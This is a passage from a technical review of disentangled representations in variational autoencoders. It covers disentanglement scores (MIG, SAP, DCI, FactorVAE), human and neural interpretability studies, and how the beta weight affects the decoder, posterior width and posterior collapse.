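The covariance of the two coordinates is half the variance of a minus half the variance of b, which is zero. Because the coordinates are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. But a larger object has a higher value on both, so neither is a size axis.

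This rotation relies on the factors being Gaussian, but Locatello and colleagues give a construction for any independent factors with a density. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts that to the matching standard Gaussian value, rotates, and then reverses the conversions. For example, if two independent factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and both start at 0.5, then with a 45-degree rotation, raising one factor to 0.9 moves both new coordinates from 0.5 to about 0.82, even though they are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

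Higgins and colleagues make a similar point about principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two older methods whose independent coordinates do not generally line up with the generative factors. Coordinates that do line up with the factors may also be correlated. For example, height and weight are correlated in people, so a code that represents each with its own coordinate must have correlated coordinates.

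### How the main scores work

Each of the usual scores needs either labels for the factors or a program that can generate pictures with chosen factor values. Higgins and colleagues' score tests whether a simple classifier can tell which factor the experimenter held fixed:

1. Pick a factor at random, for example size.
2. Draw pairs of pictures that have the same size but differ at random in everything else.
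3. Encode both pictures of each pair and record the absolute difference between their posterior means on every coordinate.
4. Average these differences over the pairs. If one coordinate carries size alone, its average is close to zero.
5. Train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from the averages. Its accuracy is the score.

This procedure has a loophole. If a model ignores one of five factors, no coordinate's average drops when that factor is fixed, and the classifier can learn to recognise the factor by the absence of a drop. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score closes this loophole. It fixes one factor across a batch of pictures, divides each coordinate's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole data set, and keeps only the index of the coordinate with the smallest ratio. A majority vote then assigns each index to one factor. An ignored factor has no index of its own, so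 a model that ignores one of five factors can score only about 80%.

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses no classifier. The mutual information between a coordinate and a factor is the average number of nats by which knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about the factor. For each factor, MIG takes the difference between the most informative coordinate and the runner-up and divides it by the factor's entropy. It then averages over the factors. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If its best coordinate carries 1.0 nats about it and the second best carries 0.3, the factor scores

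(1.0 − 0.3) / 1.39 = 0.50.

A rotation can bring the gap to zero without losing any information. If size and brightness each take the values 1 to 4, independently and with equal probability, and each has its own coordinate, both factors score 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one coordinate proportional to the sum of the factors and the other to their difference. The sum and the difference each alone carry 0.45 nats of information about size, so the gap is zero. But the two coordinates together still determine the size exactly.

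Separated attribute predictability (SAP) also measures the gap between the best coordinate and the runner-up, but it scores each coordinate by how well that coordinate alone predicts the factor in a linear model, rather than by mutual information.

Eastwood and Williams's DCI scores measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A prediction model, such as a set of decision trees, estimates each factor from all the coordinates, and the scores use how much each coordinate contributed to each prediction. A coordinate's disentanglement score is one minus the entropy of its contributions across the factors, with entropy scaled to a maximum of 1. With two factors, a coordinate that contributes 90% to size and 10% to brightness scores 0.53, and one that contributes equally to both scores 0. The overall disentanglement score averages these, giving more weight to coordinates that contribute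 more. Completeness is calculated with the same formula for each factor across the coordinates, and informativeness comes from the prediction error.

These scores fall at very different rates as mixing increases. The table shows them for a noiseless code for two independent Gaussian factors, rotated by three angles. Here SAP uses the share of variance that a linear regression explains, DCI uses the weights of a linear regression, and MIG uses twenty bins.

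| Score | 0° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins classifier | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| SAP | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | about 0.2 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

At 30 degrees both coordinates are heavily mixed, but fixing one factor still reduces the variation in one coordinate more than in the other. That difference is enough for the classifier and the majority vote to identify the factor, so a perfect score on either is weak evidence that an axis encodes only one factor.

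MIG and SAP have a different weakness. As *A Sober Look* points out, they measure compactness and do not penalise a coordinate for carrying several factors. Suppose that one coordinate stores two four-valued factors, a and b, as 4a + b, and the other coordinate stores nothing. MIG is 1 because the first coordinate alone determines both factors, whereas DCI disentanglement is 0.

### How far the scores agree

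Locatello and colleagues computed six scores for more than 12,000 trained models. They compared each pair of scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order. On dSprites and on versions of it with random colours or a painted background, all the scores correlated strongly except Modularity, which uses mutual information to test whether each coordinate depends on one factor. On noisy dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, the correlations were mild. The strongest correlations were between the Higgins classifier and FactorVAE scores, as expected from the table, and between MIG and DCI disentanglement.

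MIG and DCI disentanglement agree closely even though they measure different properties. *A Sober Look* examined this by applying each formula to the same table of relations between coordinates and factors. MIG and SAP then agreed strongly with DCI completeness and less well with DCI disentanglement. Estimating the table with decision trees, mutual information or linear classifiers also generally produced different rankings of the same models. *A Sober Look* recommends the DCI formula, ideally with both decision trees and mutual information.

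Agreement across thousands of models, many of them poor, does not guarantee agreement about two good ones. *A Sober Look* shows two Shapes3D models whose traversals look about equally clean. One has a MIG of 0.66 and the other 0.33, but their DCI disentanglement is 0.77 and 0.94, so the two scores rank them in opposite orders. (Scores also vary between random seeds, which a later section covers.)

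### Circular, divided and correlated factors

Hue and rotation are circular, so the end of their range meets the beginning. A single coordinate has to cut the circle somewhere, and two nearly identical pictures on either side of the cut then get distant codes. With two coordinates, a model can keep the circle whole. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a beta-VAE with β = 4 that did this. It encoded the ten floor hues of Shapes3D as ten clusters in the plane of two of its 24 coordinates.

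MIG is close to zero for such an arrangement. If the ten hues sit evenly around a circle, the horizontal coordinate carries 1.75 nats of information about hue and the vertical one carries 1.61. MIG divides the difference by the entropy of hue, 2.30 nats, which gives 0.06. DCI disentanglement can still be perfect, because neither coordinate carries information about anything except hue. The two coordinates are easy to understand together as a colour wheel, but calling either one "floor hue" would be misleading, because the hue can change while that coordinate stays fixed. Factors split across coordinates may explain part of the gap between the two scores in Leeb and colleagues' own results, where a model with β = 4 and 24 coordinates had a DCI disentanglement of 0.67 and a MIG of 0.17.

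The symmetric shapes in dSprites also prevent even an ideal encoder from reaching the maximum score. A picture of a square fits four rotation labels equally well, so it lacks 1.39 nats of the information in its label, and no encoder can recover that information.

Correlated factors can lower the score of a perfect code. If size and brightness are Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, and each has its own clean coordinate, the size coordinate also carries about 0.5 nats of information about brightness. With twenty bins, MIG drops to about 0.8. DCI is less affected because its prediction model takes all the coordinates as input and doesn't need the size coordinate to predict brightness.

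But DCI can still attribute a property to a coordinate that is only correlated with it. In one of Leeb and colleagues' models, DCI attributed the object's scale to coordinate 4. To test this, they replaced the value of one coordinate at a time, decoded the result and encoded the new picture. Changing coordinate 20 altered the scale and also shifted coordinate 4, but changing coordinate 4 did not shift coordinate 20. A score they built from this procedure was consistently higher than DCI disentanglement, and they conclude that the DCI scores were too low. The difference between the two scores cannot establish which is right, but the example of coordinate 4 shows that a coordinate can predict a property without controlling it.

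The classifier and FactorVAE scores avoid correlated factors by generating pictures in which everything except the fixed factor varies freely, which isn't possible with a collection of photographs. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that the "smile" coordinate in a model of celebrity faces sometimes also added sunglasses. They suspect this is because celebrities photographed in sunglasses tend to be smiling.

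### Whether people understand high-scoring codes

None of these scores involves a person, but Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested people directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a starting picture, a target picture and a slider for each latent coordinate. They moved the sliders until the decoded picture matched the target closely enough, and could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds. Someone who understands what the sliders do should succeed more often and with less effort.

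One experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. Each data set had three models with five coordinates: an ordinary autoencoder (which has no KL term), a VAE, and a ground-truth model whose sliders were the actual factors. Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, and 15 per data set did this task.

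| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

Participants did better with models that had higher scores, but each data set had only three models, and only the difference between the autoencoder and the ground truth was statistically clear. Both VAEs had a DCI disentanglement of 0.40, but participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the ground truth. In a pilot in which three people thought aloud, one found it confusing that two sliders of the dSprites VAE were "moving the object in the diagonal way". The Sinelines VAE had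 separate sliders for slope and height.

The other participants did a task closer to ordinary practice, judging from static traversals or example pictures whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. This task did not separate the models. With example pictures on Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground truth. People who thought aloud said they simply matched pictures by eye. For circular factors such as rotation, accuracy fell close to chance, one in three, because the low and high ends look alike. People can answer questions about a traversal without understanding the coordinate, which is a concern for naming axes.

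For handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors, Ross and colleagues recruited another 105 people, 15 per model. With five coordinates, participants matched 38% of the targets with the autoencoder and 40% with the VAE. They matched 62% with a β-TCVAE, a relative of the beta-VAE that puts extra weight only on the statistical dependence between coordinates, and 73% with a version that also learned from digit labels. The β-TCVAE reconstructs digits less accurately, so its sliders may cover a smaller range of pictures, which could by itself make matching easier. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants did better still with the version that used labels, which reconstructed digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE. Ten students also tried to name the sliders. They called one β-TCVAE slider "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob", names that are consistent with each other but hardly describe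 a single property.

Two later studies asked people to label coordinates learned from faces. In one, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) showed 300 people traversals of the 11 coordinates that a beta-VAE had learned to use, with 17 possible answers including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label, against 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear coordinate to 70.5% for the clearest. So the coordinates do mean something to people, but for a typical coordinate about two thirds of the raters did not choose the most popular label.

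Soulos and Isik report a higher rate for a FactorVAE, where 16 of 24 coordinates got a label. They did the rating themselves, and had picked the model for its high score on a label-free measure of disentanglement. Even then, the labels did not match the coordinates one to one. Three coordinates were called "hair", two "background", and one "lighting/face width".

### Beta-VAE coordinates and neurons in macaques

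Higgins and colleagues (2021) labelled these coordinates in a brain study that compared beta-VAE coordinates with earlier recordings of 159 neurons. The neurons were in a face-selective area of two macaques that had looked at the same 2,100 faces. For each neuron, they predicted the firing rate from all the coordinates, using a regression that favours few non-zero weights, and then measured how concentrated the weight was on one coordinate. This alignment score in effect measures compactness, with neurons in place of factors.

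The beta-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including an ordinary VAE, an autoencoder, a face-recognition network and a hand-built model of faces. The beta-VAE did about as well as small subsets of the neurons. Across 400 beta-VAEs, alignment had a 0.96 correlation with the label-free measure of disentanglement that Soulos and Isik later used.

When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of neurons, alignment dropped sharply, so their evidence is about the axes in particular. Most comparisons between models and brains can't detect whether axes match, because they use a regression on all the coordinates, which predicts equally well after any rotation of the code. Soulos and Isik used such a regression on brain scans of four people, which may be why their disentangled model predicted activity in face-selective regions only about as well as a standard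 VAE did. Their scans also averaged over far too many neurons to test for matches with single cells.

The match in macaques covers only part of the neural code. For about 10% of the neurons, a single beta-VAE coordinate explained more than half as much variance as all 50 coordinates of the hand-built model together. Soulos and Isik say that only a handful of neurons aligned strongly with single coordinates. The beta-VAE also retained less information about the faces than most of the alternatives. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of cropped frontal views with neutral lighting and no strong expressions.

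They conclude that the brain may plausibly be optimising for disentanglement. The data are compatible with that, but two systems can arrive at similar axes through different kinds of learning. A matching neuron also doesn't show that a coordinate has been named correctly. If both respond to a mixture of age and face shape, they will align well, but "age" will be the wrong label for both.

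## What the beta weight changes in the model

The beta-VAE in the macaque study differs from the ordinary VAE it outperformed only in the weight β on the KL term. Neither axes nor distances appear in that term, so a larger β can make a latent space easier to interpret only indirectly, by changing the width of the posteriors and the decoder that training produces.

### A limit on the KL term

Higgins and colleagues derive the objective from a problem with a budget. The model should reconstruct the data as well as possible while the KL term stays below a limit ε:

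maximise E[log p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) < ε.

The standard way to handle such a limit is to subtract the excess over it, multiplied by a number β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β (KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − ε).

For a given β, the term βε is constant and does not affect training. Dropping it leaves the beta-VAE objective. At the optimum, β is the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction improves as the KL limit rises. At β = 4, allowing one more nat of KL would improve the reconstruction term by about four nats. A tighter limit corresponds to a larger β.

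The case for β values above 1 rests on a separate hypothesis, because nothing in this derivation favours them. Higgins and colleagues assume that at least some of the factors behind the data are independent. A tight limit should push the model towards an efficient code, and the KL term pulls the posterior towards a prior with independent coordinates, so they expect a higher β to encourage a code with one coordinate per factor.

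One link in this argument is weaker than it looks. They write that the KL term encourages conditional independence, meaning that the coordinates are independent of each other given the picture. But a diagonal posterior has this property at every β, by construction. Someone who reads the axes cares about independence across the whole data set, which depends on the aggregate posterior. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, uses an older result that splits the KL term, averaged over the data, into two parts:

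average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The mutual information I(x; z) is the number of nats the code carries about the data, and the other part of the average KL measures the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Raising β penalises both. In the earlier example, a coordinate's posteriors have a variance of 0.04 and their means have a variance of 0.96. If its aggregate posterior is Gaussian, it already matches the prior, so the whole average KL of 1.61 nats is information. Because the match can't improve, penalising that coordinate more can only remove information.

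Higgins and colleagues expected raising β to have a drawback, and in their experiments the disentanglement score rose and then fell as β increased. They attribute the fall to limited capacity, because a code that can't hold all the factors has to compress several of them together. Models with more latent coordinates needed a higher β. To compare models of different sizes, they multiply β by the number of latent coordinates and divide by the number of input values. This gives about 0.01 for their sprite model (β = 4) and 0.65 for their CelebA model (β = 250, with 32 coordinates and 12,288 input values). The normalised values still differ by a factor of more than 60, and the decoder is part of the reason the two models are hard to compare.

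### Beta and the decoder's noise

The sprite decoder outputs pixel probabilities, while the CelebA decoder is Gaussian. If a Gaussian decoder has the mean f(z) and a fixed variance s² for every output value, the reconstruction loss is

−log p(x|z) = ‖x − f(z)‖² / 2s² + constant.

Multiplying the whole training loss by s² doesn't move its minimum, and gives

½ ‖x − f(z)‖² + βs² KL + constant.

When the Gaussian variance s² is fixed, only the product βs² affects the optimum, so raising β amounts to assuming noisier data. For example, a beta-VAE with β = 10 and s² = 0.1 has the same optimum as an ordinary VAE with s² = 1. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (Kim and Lee, 2024) shows that the gradients also differ only by a constant factor, which changing the learning rate can offset.

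Many programs leave out s² and minimise a squared error plus β times the KL term. If the program sums the squared errors over all output values, the implied variance is ½. If it averages them over the 12,288 values of a small colour picture, the implied variance is 6,144. A β of 1 in the averaging program is therefore equivalent to a β of 12,288 in the summing program. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1 multiplies the variance of the data by 65,025, which has the same effect as dividing β by that number.

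Kim and Lee conclude that nobody can reproduce a study that reports β but gives neither the decoder variance nor the code. The same caution applies to the KL weights, from 0.01 down to one millionth, of the image-generator decoders mentioned earlier.

Decoders that output pixel probabilities have no variance that could offset a change in β, so β = 4 has a definite meaning in the sprite model. β also has an effect of its own when the variance s² is trained along with the other parameters, because the "constant" in the loss then includes a multiple of log s², which changes during training.

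### A linear model worked through

A linear VAE shows what the product βs² does. Suppose the data vary independently along three principal directions, with variances 9, 4 and 1.5. The decoder has a fixed s² of 1, and each of its three latent coordinates z controls one direction through a weight w, so the decoded value is wz. (Why coordinates line up with these directions is a matter for the next section.)

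For a given weight, the best posterior variance is β/(w² + β). After inserting the best encoder, the remaining cost for a direction with variance v is, up to a constant,

(β/2) [log(w² + β) + v/(w² + β)].

This is lowest when w² = v − β. If β is larger than v, no real w satisfies the equation, and the best weight is zero.

| β | w² for variance 9 | w² for variance 4 | w² for variance 1.5 | Information in the code |
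|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.99 nats |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 nats |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 nats |

The squared weights are the diagonal entries of the pullback metric, so the table also shows how β changes distances. As β rises, every direction is stretched less, but the stretching becomes relatively more uneven. The first squared stretch is 2.7 times the second at β = 1, 3.5 times at β = 2, and six times at β = 3, and the ratio grows without limit as β approaches 4. This happens because raising β subtracts the same amount from both squared stretches, which increases their ratio while leaving their difference unchanged.

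A higher β also blurs the output. Encoding a data point and decoding its posterior mean multiplies the point's deviation from the average by 1 − β/v along each direction the model still encodes, where v is the data's variance in that direction. In the direction with variance 9, the reconstruction keeps 89% of the deviation at β = 1 and 44% at β = 5.

As β rises, the model drops directions in order of variance, smallest first, which may not match their importance to a person. The direction with variance 1.5 disappears once β reaches 1.5. In a picture, that direction might encode the shape of a small object, while the direction with variance 9 encodes the background colour. Higgins and colleagues noticed in their own models that a higher β could lose factors that make only minor changes to the pixels. In a traversal of the β = 5 model, one axis would change the output and the other two would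 have no effect. This model would look tidier than the β = 1 model because it captures less of the variation in the data.

### How beta penalises stretch in a nonlinear decoder

In the linear model, the stretch is the same everywhere. Kumar and Poole (2020) study what β does when the stretch varies. In *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, they average out the encoder's random draw to get an approximate objective that requires no sampling. The argument below assumes a Gaussian decoder with s² = 1.

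1. Write h for the posterior mean of a picture x and Σ for its posterior covariance. Expand the reconstruction loss around h to second order. With a decoder that is close to linear over the width of the posterior, the noise adds ½ tr(JᵀJ Σ) to the loss, where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries and J is the decoder Jacobian at h.
2. Write out β times the KL term, which is (β/2)(‖h‖² + tr Σ − log det Σ − d) for d latent coordinates.
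3. Choose Σ to minimise the sum. The answer is Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹, so the posterior is narrow in the directions that the decoder stretches strongly.
4. Put this Σ back into the loss. The trace terms cancel against the constant, leaving

½ ‖x − f(h)‖² + (β/2) ‖h‖² + (β/2) log det(I + JᵀJ/β).

The result is an ordinary autoencoder loss with two penalties. One pulls the codes towards the origin, and the other limits the stretch. They work against each other: moving every code to half its distance from the origin would force the decoder to stretch twice as much to produce the same pictures. For a linear decoder the expansion is exact, and minimising this loss gives the weights in the table. (Kumar and Poole remark in passing that multiplying the KL term by β is like using a decoder variance of 1/β. This appears to be a slip, since the equivalent variance is β.)

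The logarithm in the stretch penalty has a large effect on distortion. For a direction with squared stretch g that is perpendicular to the others, the cost is (β/2) log(1 + g/β). At β = 4 it grows like this:

| Squared stretch | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 |

From the second row to the third, the squared stretch grows by a factor of ten thousand, but the penalty grows by a factor of less than four. Once a region is strongly stretched, stretching it further adds little to the penalty. The decoder for two clusters in the earlier section had a slope of 1,490 at the border and 0.80 at a cluster centre. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.096 at the border and 0.021 at the centre, although the squared stretch differs by a factor of about 3.5 million. A penalty proportional to the squared stretch would penalise the border far more heavily. The formula approaches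 such a penalty only where g is much smaller than β. There the penalty is about g/2 whatever β is, so raising β further hardly strengthens it.

The penalty also applies only at the codes of data points, because training averages it over the data set. If the data set has no digit halfway between a 0 and a 1, the penalty does not include the decoder's stretch halfway between their codes. The decoder can therefore be steep in the regions where a latent plot is most misleading about similarity.

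Both conclusions depend on an approximation that is most accurate for small β, when posteriors are narrow. Kumar and Poole compared it with the true objective on 5,000 held-out MNIST digits. The two stayed close over a wide range of β, though the gap widened as β grew. When they trained models on CelebA with a version of the two penalties that needs less computation, the generated faces were about as good as those of beta-VAEs.

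At a border between clusters, the expansion can fail even for fairly small β, because a posterior may be wide enough to reach across the jump and soften it. In the earlier two-cluster example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the maximum slope to about 8, ten times the slope of 0.80 inside a cluster. By the formula for Σ, a posterior inside a cluster has that standard deviation when β is about 0.0065. Quadrupling β doubles the standard deviation to about 0.2. This halves the maximum slope to about 4, five times the slope inside a cluster, and makes the region of blended outputs twice as wide.

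So raising β reduces the worst distortion by making codes near the border ambiguous. But if the slope inside the clusters stayed at 0.80, the rule would lower the slope at the border to 0.80 only when the posterior standard deviation reached 1. The posterior would then be as wide as the prior, and the coordinate would carry almost no information.

The formula for Σ also makes the posterior widths useful for reading a latent plot. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, derive a simple relation for models with diagonal posteriors that minimise the summed squared error:

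stretch along coordinate j = √(β/2) / σⱼ(x).

If one picture's posterior has a σ of 0.05 on some coordinate and another's has 0.2, the decoder stretches that coordinate four times as much around the first picture. The stretch times σ equals √(β/2) everywhere, so the posterior noise has the same size after decoding for every picture and coordinate. β sets that size but doesn't require the stretch to be uniform, because the encoder can compensate for a larger stretch with a narrower posterior.

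The relation assumes that β/2 is small compared with the variance of the data, and it fails for weak coordinates. In the linear example, where s² = 1, the squared stretch times the posterior variance should equal β. At β = 1, this product is 0.89 for the strongest coordinate but 0.33 for the weakest.

### The overlap of posteriors

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, reach a similar view of β without approximating the decoder. They rewrite the beta-VAE objective for a Gaussian prior and Gaussian posteriors. After multiplying all codes by √β, and apart from a constant, it becomes

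ELBO + ((β − 1)/2) log det S(x),

where S(x) is the covariance of the rescaled posterior. A beta-VAE with β above 1 is thus an ordinary VAE with a bonus for wide posteriors. At β = 4, doubling the standard deviation on one coordinate earns a bonus of 2.08 nats, which the model must weigh against the loss in reconstruction.

They conclude that β mainly controls how far the posteriors of different data points overlap. Suppose two pictures have means 1 apart on the only coordinate that separates them. If both posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.2, they share about 1% of their area, and the decoder can nearly always tell the pictures apart. If the standard deviation is 0.5, they share about 32%, and the decoder often receives a code that could have come from either picture.

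Some overlap makes a latent space easier to interpret. When two pictures share codes, the decoder has to output a compromise between them, which is closer to both if the pictures are alike. Training therefore favours giving nearby codes to similar pictures. With almost no overlap, this pressure disappears and the encoding can become what Mathieu and colleagues call a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes may belong to unrelated pictures. With too much overlap, a code carries little information about which picture produced it. The right amount depends on the data, which is one reason no single β suits every model.

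The bonus depends only on the volume of the posterior, so moving the means or rotating the latent space doesn't change it. If the encoder can use any Gaussian posterior and the prior is the standard one, rotation leaves the entire objective unchanged, so β can't favour meaningful axes over a rotated set. Diagonal posteriors remove some of this freedom, which is how β can affect the axes indirectly. In experiments on dSprites, Mathieu and colleagues found that raising β with the standard prior didn't improve the FactorVAE score, though scores varied widely between training runs.

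They also tested whether a higher β brings the aggregate posterior closer to the prior, using pinwheel-shaped data and a prior made of four Gaussian clusters. A very large β made the match worse. As β grows, the Gaussian posterior for each data point approaches the aggregate posterior, and a single Gaussian can't match the shape of four clusters.

### Posterior collapse

In the linear example, the coordinates collapse one at a time, at β = 1.5, 4 and 9. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the last threshold to nonlinear networks. They propose that a VAE with a fixed Gaussian variance s² collapses completely once s² exceeds the largest variance of the data along any principal direction. For a beta-VAE, βs² replaces s² in this condition.

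They tested the rule on artificial data with eight dimensions and a largest variance of 1, using networks with two hidden layers and four latent coordinates. The KL term fell to zero at a decoder variance of about 1, as predicted. Their preprocessed version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, has a largest variance of 22.15, so with s² = 1 the rule predicts complete collapse at a β of about 22. The rule is approximate, and it doesn't predict the lower values of β at which individual coordinates disappear.

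Training can also collapse a coordinate worth keeping. Demisse describes a feedback loop in which, as a posterior widens towards the prior, the decoder receives more noise from that coordinate and relies on it less. This weakens the gradient that would narrow the posterior again, and if the gradient fades faster than the pull of the KL term, the coordinate collapses. This is especially likely with decoders that predict each pixel from those already generated, because they can model much of the image without the code.

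Demisse's remedy adds less noise in the sampling step than the KL term assumes. It reduced the number of collapsed coordinates from 16 to 1 on black-and-white MNIST digits and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. With this change, however, the KL term no longer measures how much information the decoder receives. A collapsed coordinate is also not always a fault, since the best solution to the linear example at β = 2 drops the third direction.

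### Why disentanglement scores fall at high beta

In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) connect collapse to the inverted U that Higgins and colleagues observed. They trained convolutional VAEs with 15 latent coordinates on dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographs of MPI3D, using eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds per value. On all three data sets, MIG and SAP peaked at an intermediate β and then declined, most clearly on MPI3D.

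Their explanation is that each score measures the gap between the best and second-best coordinates. If the code carries no information about the factors, both scores are zero, however well the model would otherwise have separated the factors.

Suppose the three principal directions in the linear example are the generative factors, so that every live coordinate carries exactly one factor at every β. SAP calculated from sampled codes, as in Vu and colleagues' linear analysis, is only 0.66 at β = 1, and it falls to 0.43 at β = 2 and 0.15 at β = 5. Calculated from posterior means, which contain no sampling noise, it is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 at the same values of β. No factors mix in either case, so a low score at high β can mean that axes are faint or missing rather than that each carries several factors.

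Vu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a linear model. The encoder multiplies the data by a matrix B and adds Gaussian noise, and the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix A and adds its own Gaussian noise. Training learns both matrices and both noise covariances. At any stationary point, each of the four satisfies an equation involving the others. The theorem states that for every β above 1, repeatedly updating the parameters with these equations leads to complete collapse, in which A and B shrink to zero, the decoder's noise has the full covariance of the data, and the encoder's noise matches the prior.

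The proof shows that after n rounds of updates, the size of B is at most a constant times β⁻ⁿ, because the covariance of the encoder's noise never exceeds that of the prior. When β is above 1, this bound goes to zero as n grows. Vu and colleagues ran simulations with 100 output values, ten latent coordinates and five factors, starting each setting from 50 random points. With both the update equations and an ordinary gradient-based optimiser, the scores dropped abruptly towards zero once β exceeded 1.

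This seems to contradict the table above, where the linear model still carries 1.10 nats at β = 2. But the table fixes the decoder's noise, s², at 1, while the theorem lets training choose it freely in every direction.

With a fixed s², the average squared error of the optimal model in any live direction works out to βs². But the best noise variance for a given error is equal to that error. At β = 1 the two agree. At β = 2 the error is always twice the current variance, so an update that sets the variance equal to the error doubles it. For the direction with variance 9, starting from s² = 1:

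| Decoder variance s² | βs² | Squared weight | Squared error, which becomes the next s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

The model eventually treats all variation in the data as noise. This happens for any β above 1, though it takes more rounds when β is close to 1.

This result requires each direction to have its own learned noise level. If all three directions in the example instead share one learned noise variance and β is 1.2, that variance settles at 2.5 and the squared weights are 6, 1 and 0. The direction with variance 1.5 has no live coordinate, so its error stays at 1.5, which keeps the shared noise variance lower. A theorem about freely learned covariances therefore doesn't imply that an ordinary beta-VAE collapses at β = 1.01.

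It doesn't directly cover Vu and colleagues' image experiments either, because the decoders there output pixel probabilities and have no noise covariance to learn. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the decline in those models is more gradual than in the linear one. But in these models too, pressure on the KL term removes the information that the scores depend on, which can account for the falling side of the inverted U. The rise from β = 1 to the peak needs a different explanation, because the code is already losing information there.

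To prevent the decline, Vu and colleagues add λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss. In the linear model, this term keeps some weight on reconstruction however large the learned noise becomes, and the code stayed informative even at β = 32. For images, they trained beta-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then for another 50,000 with the extra term. At high β, a positive λ improved reconstruction and stabilised the disentanglement scores MIG and SAP.

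It is unclear how much of this effect is new, because the extra term partly undoes the increase in β. For a Gaussian decoder with s² fixed at 1, adding the term is exactly equivalent to using a beta of β/(1 + 2λ). With β = 32 and λ = 32, the largest value in their image experiments, the effective beta would be 0.49. When the decoder outputs pixel probabilities, the equivalence is not exact, but the term still shifts the balance towards reconstruction. The natural comparison would be with an ordinary beta-VAE trained at a lower β. Vu and colleagues' method for choosing β and λ also uses MIG, which requires labels. They note that preserving information does not by itself make the coordinates match the generative factors.

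### Learning beta during training

β can also be learned during training. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) divide the reconstruction loss by one learned number, a, and the KL term by another, c. They add a + c to the loss so that the numbers can't grow without limit. The ratio a/c then acts as β. It was 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on a version of MPI3D with real objects, 2.34 on Falcor3D (renderings of a living room) and 0.95 on Isaac3D (renderings of a robot arm in a kitchen). When they separately searched over fixed values, a β below 1 tended to give better scores on MPI3D and Isaac3D, contrary to the original recommendation.

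The learned ratio depends on the relative size of the reconstruction loss R and the KL term K, and therefore also on the units of the data, but not on what the coordinates mean. The loss R/a + K/c + a + c is lowest when a = √R and c = √K, so the ratio a/c tends towards √(R/K). Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues did use labels elsewhere, in a disentanglement score that helped them decide when to stop training and choose other settings.

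The resulting models reconstructed the data better than the beta-VAEs with a hand-picked β on all four data sets, but they did not consistently have a higher MIG. On dSprites, both methods had a MIG of 0.30. On Isaac3D, the learned weighting had a MIG of 0.17, compared with 0.22 for a fixed β of 2.

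## Why latent axes sometimes line up with recognisable factors

A standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation. The ELBO doesn't favour any rotation either, as long as the posteriors can rotate with the codes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) prove this in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

Yet the sprite model of Higgins and colleagues learned separate coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and scale without labels. Something other than the prior must favour some axes over others.

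### Factors that enter one at a time

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess et al., 2018) proposes that the axes separate because factors differ in how much they improve reconstruction. Under a very tight limit on the KL term, the best code contains only the information that raises the log-likelihood most. For sprites this is position, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong. As the limit loosens, the code represents position more precisely, until another nat of information about position would improve reconstruction less than a first nat about size. The code then begins to include size, and later other factors.

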